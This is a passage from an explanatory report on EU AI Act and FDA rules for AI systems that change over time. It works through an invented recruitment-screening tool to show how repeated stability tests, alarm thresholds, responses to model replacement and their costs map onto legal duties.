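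Articles 72 and 86 are in a different chapter from the postponed duties. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so formally both articles already apply. In practice, they probably have little effect so far, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only on the later dates. A rejected applicant could argue that Article 86 applies now because it refers directly to the Annex III list, but the outcome would be uncertain.

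Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. A provider that launches a credit model in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private lenders after December without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to leave models unchanged, even those that have become less accurate. A recruitment tool built on a language model is likely to lose the exemption sooner, because suppliers retire old versions and switching to a new one may count as a significant change.

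Fewer of the Act's requirements may apply to medical devices and other regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product laws offer equivalent protection and the Act's requirements can therefore be limited. These limits may affect Articles 9 to 15, including the rules on testing, logs and consistent performance.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the general duties into concrete procedures. A provider doesn't have to follow them, but if it does, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standards cover. This presumption applies only once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but the work took much longer.

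EN 18286, cited in October 2026, covers the quality management system that providers need under Article 17. This includes written procedures for testing, managing changes and monitoring after launch. The standard can help a provider organise repeated tests, but following it does not create a presumption that the AI system is accurate or robust enough under Article 15.

Separate standards on accuracy and robustness are still in preparation as prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5, though catalogues disagree on the part numbers. Until the EU cites them, a provider can't rely on a harmonised standard to show that its system performs "consistently".

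It is uncertain how specific these standards will be. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's research centre wants a small number of general requirements that are also clear enough to apply to particular uses. They consider this combination hardly feasible. They also criticise the existing and planned work on robustness for dealing almost entirely with neural networks, whereas many credit and fraud models use decision trees. They propose adding standards for individual sectors and a regularly updated collection of test methods, to which providers could contribute their experience.

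### Planned changes and drift in US medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for planned changes to medical devices that use AI. Congress gave it the power to approve "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and it published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

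1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to recalibrate a sepsis model every year. Its plan could allow an update only if the updated model has an AUC of at least 0.80 and a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1 on new patients. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that meet these conditions without a new application, as long as the device stays within its intended use.

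The AI Act's exemption for planned changes works similarly, except that the provider of a European recruitment tool assesses its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer makes any of the changes. The FDA's guidance is also clearer about what a plan should contain.

A change control plan covers only the changes a manufacturer makes to its device. The FDA has noted that changes in patients, clinical practice and data can also make a device less reliable. On 30 September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use, including how manufacturers and hospitals detect such drift, what should trigger a closer investigation and how they respond. The request was not guidance and created no new duties. In the EU, Article 72 will require providers to collect performance data, but it does not specify how they should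 separate drift from chance.

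## How would a stability test serve a high-risk system in practice?

Suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applications. The tool sends each application to another firm's hosted language model, which returns a score out of 100 and a short reason. Employers invite everyone who scores at least 65. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses nearly the same case. By using a general-purpose model for recruitment, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, so it is responsible for a model that another firm controls. The company, its test plan and the plan's numbers are invented.

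### Questions from a recruitment toolkit

Punzi and colleagues published a toolkit for companies in this position, which researchers developed with a bank's software and compliance teams. They agreed on terms and a scenario, a recruitment tool built on another firm's model. They then turned Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and its list of required technical documentation, into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Finally, they looked for information that such a company needs but may be unable to get.

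Several of the questions call for repeated tests:

- Does the design let the company check that accuracy and robustness last throughout the lifecycle, and what are the limits of these checks, such as their frequency?
- Could errors in a third party's system cause inconsistencies in the tool, and how would the company detect them during use?
- Which changes count as substantial modifications? The toolkit's example of a possible one is replacing the underlying language model with a new version.
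- How do recruiters learn that two candidates' scores are too close to separate statistically?

The toolkit doesn't prescribe a number of runs or an alarm threshold, so the company still has to design the tests. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the toolkit with users in real recruitment. They also ask which measures "guarantee" lasting accuracy, which is too much to expect of any test, since monitoring can only shorten the time before someone notices a drop in accuracy.

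### The test plan

| Part of the plan | The company's choice |
|---|---|
| Fixed test set | 200 clear applications and 100 close to the cut-off |
| Altered copies | 50 clear applications without one required qualification, and 50 with only a new layout |
| Fresh labelled sample | 200 recent applications each quarter, which two recruiters judge without seeing the tool's score |
| Runs | 20 per item for the baseline, then 5 per item each month |
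| Schedule | Monthly runs spread over a full week, plus an hourly check with a cheap change detector |
| Records | Full input and output, time, model name and version, prompt, settings, cut-off and the tool's own software version |

The fixed set shows whether the tool has changed, and the fresh sample shows whether it still suits current applicants and jobs. The company tests the complete tool because a fault in the software that reads CVs could change the scores even if the model stayed the same.

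With the altered copies, testers know the right answers without waiting to see how anyone performs on the job. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) describes a general framework for building such tests. Chen and Xiao also use a validity score alongside their flip rate, measuring the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate scores higher.

Comparing verdicts across repeated runs is not enough to test a system's stability. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) audited four open models by removing required qualifications from invented résumés or adding preferred ones. They ran each of the 210 résumés 20 times per model at temperature zero, for 16,800 evaluations. For one software engineer, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 without three required qualifications. But when asked for a yes-or-no verdict, the model shortlisted every version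 every time, so a test that compared only verdicts between runs would have found perfect stability.

The company can use the same copies to test the stated reasons. When Roy and colleagues asked whether particular qualifications were present, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing required ones, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The company therefore measures how often two runs give the same main reason, using a fixed list of categories, and how often the stated facts match the application.

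Labels from recruiters are less certain. Roy and colleagues consulted 15 experts, who agreed with the intended order of the résumés only 81% of the time on average, even though the differences between the résumés were deliberate. The company should therefore report how often its two recruiters agree. If they agree on 85% of applications, a tool whose output matches one recruiter's labels 85% of the time does about as well as the other recruiter.

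### Majority votes and borderline applicants

The company could also make the tool itself steadier by scoring each application five times and using the majority verdict. If the less common verdict has a probability of q on each run and the runs are independent, it wins the vote with a probability of

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

| Chance of the minority verdict in one run | Chance that it wins the vote | Chance of a 3–2 split | Chance of any disagreement |
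|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | 2.3% | 23% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 26% | 67% |
| 40% | 32% | 58% | 91% |

Voting almost never selects a minority verdict that the model gives in 5% of runs, but it selects one given in 40% of runs nearly a third of the time. A recruiter should decide such cases, because more calls to the model are a poor way to settle them. If the tool sends every 3–2 split to a recruiter, the chance that it automatically issues a 40% minority verdict falls from 32% to 8.7%. Sending every disagreement reduces that chance to 1%, but recruiters would then also read 23% of the applications with only a 5% minority verdict.

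The recruiter should see how the votes split, because the winning verdict alone does not show the uncertainty. The five runs also have to be independent. If the same faulty server handles all five, they may all return a verdict that other servers would not give.

A few matching runs don't prove that a case is clear. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, screened invented résumés with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Among the borderline applications, 71 cases passed all three runs of a simple one-call procedure, but only 60 of them passed every time in three new runs.

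The number of unstable verdicts also depends on the cut-off. With GPT-5.5 and a cut-off of 0.75, 2 of 191 borderline applications got mixed verdicts over three runs. When Gao and Jiang applied a cut-off of 0.59 to the same stored scores, 15 did. Schnurr gives the example of an HR department that lowers the cut-off through the tool's settings. The company should therefore test the whole range of cut-offs it lets employers choose.

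### Alarm thresholds

The company writes down its alarm rules before it collects the monthly results:

| Measurement | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Majority verdicts on the 200 clear applications | At least 3 differ from the baseline |
| Average score on the fixed set | A statistically significant shift of more than 1 point |
| Copies without a required qualification | More than 2 of 50 score at least as high as the original |
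| Stated reasons | More than 5% of the stated facts contradict the application |
| Fresh labelled sample | At most 161 of 200 verdicts are correct |

The rule for clear applications follows from the voting formula. If the minority verdict appears in 5% of runs for each application, chance alone changes an average of 0.23 majority verdicts per month, and three or more in about 0.2% of months. The same rule would be useless for the borderline applications. If the minority verdict appears in 40% of their runs, at least 32 of the 100 majority verdicts would differ from the baseline in an average month.

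A check on average scores needs a minimum size of change as well as a significance test. If the scores for one application have a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, a shift of only 0.3 points in the average across the fixed set would be statistically significant, though it would affect few applicants.

For the labelled sample, suppose the company has declared an accuracy of 90% and set a minimum of 85%. A tool with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would get 161 or fewer applications right in about 5% of samples. But if accuracy had fallen to 80%, the alarm would go off in only about 60% of samples. The company can improve these odds by labelling more applications, and can use the sample-size formula given earlier to work out how many.

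*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) proposes dividing such measurements into levels. In its example, accuracy has boundaries at 68% and 90%, and crossing one means the system may no longer meet its requirements. A small fluctuation within a level doesn't lead to a reassessment, but the company should still tell users about any change within a level that affects how far they can rely on the results. However, a tool whose true accuracy is exactly 90% would score below 90% in about half of all samples. The company should therefore investigate when a measurement crosses a boundary, and confirm the result before changing the tool.

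### After an alarm

False alarms are likely over time. Four independent monthly rules with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would produce at least one in 38% of years. The company therefore responds in stages:

1. **Confirm the change.** It runs the affected applications again and relies only on the new results. It chose these cases because they looked unusual, so the first results probably exaggerate the change.
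2. **Find the cause.** It checks its own change log, sends the same prompts directly to the model, and runs an unchanged open model through its software as a control, which can expose a fault of its own.
3. **Limit the damage.** It returns to the earlier model version if the supplier still offers it. Otherwise, recruiters decide the affected applications until the company has fixed the problem.
4. **Reassess the tool.** It compares accuracy and robustness with the declared levels and decides whether the change is a substantial modification. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) stresses that such a modification creates a "new" system in law. It therefore needs a new baseline as well as a new assessment.
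5. **Review earlier decisions.** It identifies applications scored since the last satisfactory test and tells employers which results may be wrong.

Employers don't need a message about every software update. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that users will miss the important changes if every change is announced, and will rely on an outdated picture of the system if none are. In this example, recruiters need to hear about a change that moves many applicants across the cut-off, even if the tool still complies with the Act.

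### From measurements to legal duties

Each measurement can support some of the duties described in the previous section, but none proves compliance by itself.

| Measurement | Duty it can support | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on one application | Testing against thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | That the usual verdict is correct |
| Monthly comparison with the baseline | Monitoring (Article 72) and spotting a possible substantial modification (Article 43) | The cause of a change, or whether it affects compliance |
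| Copies without a required qualification | Testing and accuracy (Articles 9 and 15) | Whether that qualification predicts good work |
| Copies with a new layout | Robustness (Article 15) | Resistance to deliberate attacks or untested changes |
| Fresh labelled sample | Declared accuracy and its persistence (Articles 13, 15 and 72) | How rejected applicants would have performed |
| Repeated and fact-checked reasons | Interpretable outputs (Article 13) and explanations of decisions (Article 86) | Whether the stated reason produced the score |
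| Stored runs and settings | Traceable operation (Article 12) | Changes inside the supplier's system that leave no trace in the output |

### When the supplier changes the model

A new model can change what the cut-off means. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no verdicts was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the supplier changed the model and this score rose by that much, a cut-off of 65 could go from strict to lenient. The company would have to recalibrate it, even if the new model were more accurate.

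The company may not receive a warning about modifications. Schnurr finds that the Act largely leaves open how firms in the supply chain should notify each other of them. Punzi and colleagues add that model suppliers have to give their business customers only high-level documentation. The more detailed account of training and design choices goes to the authorities.

**A contract** can fill part of this gap. The company could ask for advance notice of changes to weights, default settings and hardware, prompt reports of faults, and a period when both the old and new versions are available. It should also check whether the supplier permits high-risk use. According to Schnurr, a supplier that clearly forbids turning its system into a high-risk one is exempt from one of the Act's duties to help the new provider, and it is unclear whether another duty still applies. A small company has little power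 to negotiate any of this. The Act allows for voluntary model terms for these contracts, but Punzi and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office has not yet published them.

Pinning a model version postpones the problem. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But on 14 October 2026 it gave only three months' notice that dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That leaves time for one quarterly labelled sample. The GPT-5 version dated 7 August 2025 has a shutdown date of 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. A recruitment tool may therefore have to change models several times while it is in use.

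The company can prepare by describing model replacement in its first conformity assessment. For example, it could allow a new version only if it passes every test in the plan, with a recalibrated cut-off and a fresh labelled sample. Schnurr calls the breadth of this first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines which later changes need a new assessment. It is uncertain how much freedom authorities will accept. A plan that allowed any future model to replace the current one might be too vague to count as foreseeing the change. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on substantial modifications and on responsibilities in the supply chain.

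Small changes can also add up. Suppose the company accepts any replacement that is at most 3 points less accurate than its predecessor. Four replacements that each lose 2 points would all pass, but accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%, below the minimum of 85%. The company should compare each version with the original baseline as well as with its predecessor. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but otherwise wants routine updates excluded from that category. The paper's series received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules for updates.

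Only the company's own monitoring protects it against changes that the supplier doesn't announce or notice. The company should store its own results, because a supplier may also withdraw its testing tools. OpenAI, for example, made its evaluation service read-only and set a shutdown date of 30 November 2026. The company could control updates by running an open model on its own servers, but it would then have to maintain the model and the hardware.

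### The cost

The plan requires 8,000 calls for the baseline and 2,000 per month, or 32,000 in the first year. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), GPT-5 mini took about 5.1 seconds per résumé. At that speed, the first year's tests would take about 45 hours if the calls ran one after another. At an assumed price of one cent per call, the tests would cost $320, not including the hourly change detector.

Human labels cost much more than repeated runs. If two recruiters each spend ten minutes per application on 800 applications a year, they need about 267 hours in total. A company may therefore be tempted to keep the repeated runs and drop the fresh labels, its most direct check on accuracy.

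More complicated tools also require more model calls to test. Gao and Jiang tried a procedure in which one AI agent represented the employer and another the candidate. It needed an average of 9.31 model calls per decision, so 2,000 monthly test decisions would take about 18,600 calls.

### The risk of a paper exercise

A sceptic could object that such tests will mainly produce paperwork. The company chooses its own test set and thresholds, runs the tests and, for a recruitment tool, usually carries out the conformity assessment itself. If a pilot shows that 2% of verdicts change between runs, it can set the limit at 10% and never trigger an alarm. It could also answer many of the toolkit's 488 questions without measuring anything. Tamponi and colleagues warn that vague rules on robustness leave room for such arbitrary choices.

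The published evidence does little to show how a stability test would work in practice. Two studies, one by Roy and colleagues and one by Gao and Jiang, used invented résumés in research settings, and neither followed a commercial tool through months of use. They show that repeated tests can reveal serious problems, but not that companies will act on the results.

The company can make its plan harder to fake. It can justify each threshold in terms of the harm to applicants and let a customer or outside auditor keep part of the test set secret. Once a year, someone outside the monitoring team could secretly put an older model or a higher temperature into a test copy of the tool. If this triggers no alarm, the company knows its monitoring doesn't work.

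The monitoring plan also needs a reliable revision history. According to the text of the AI Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the plan is part of the technical documentation. Punzi and colleagues ask how a company protects the record of revisions to the plan so that an auditor can verify what changed and when. With such a record, an auditor could see if a company had raised its limit from 2% to 10% the day after an alarm.
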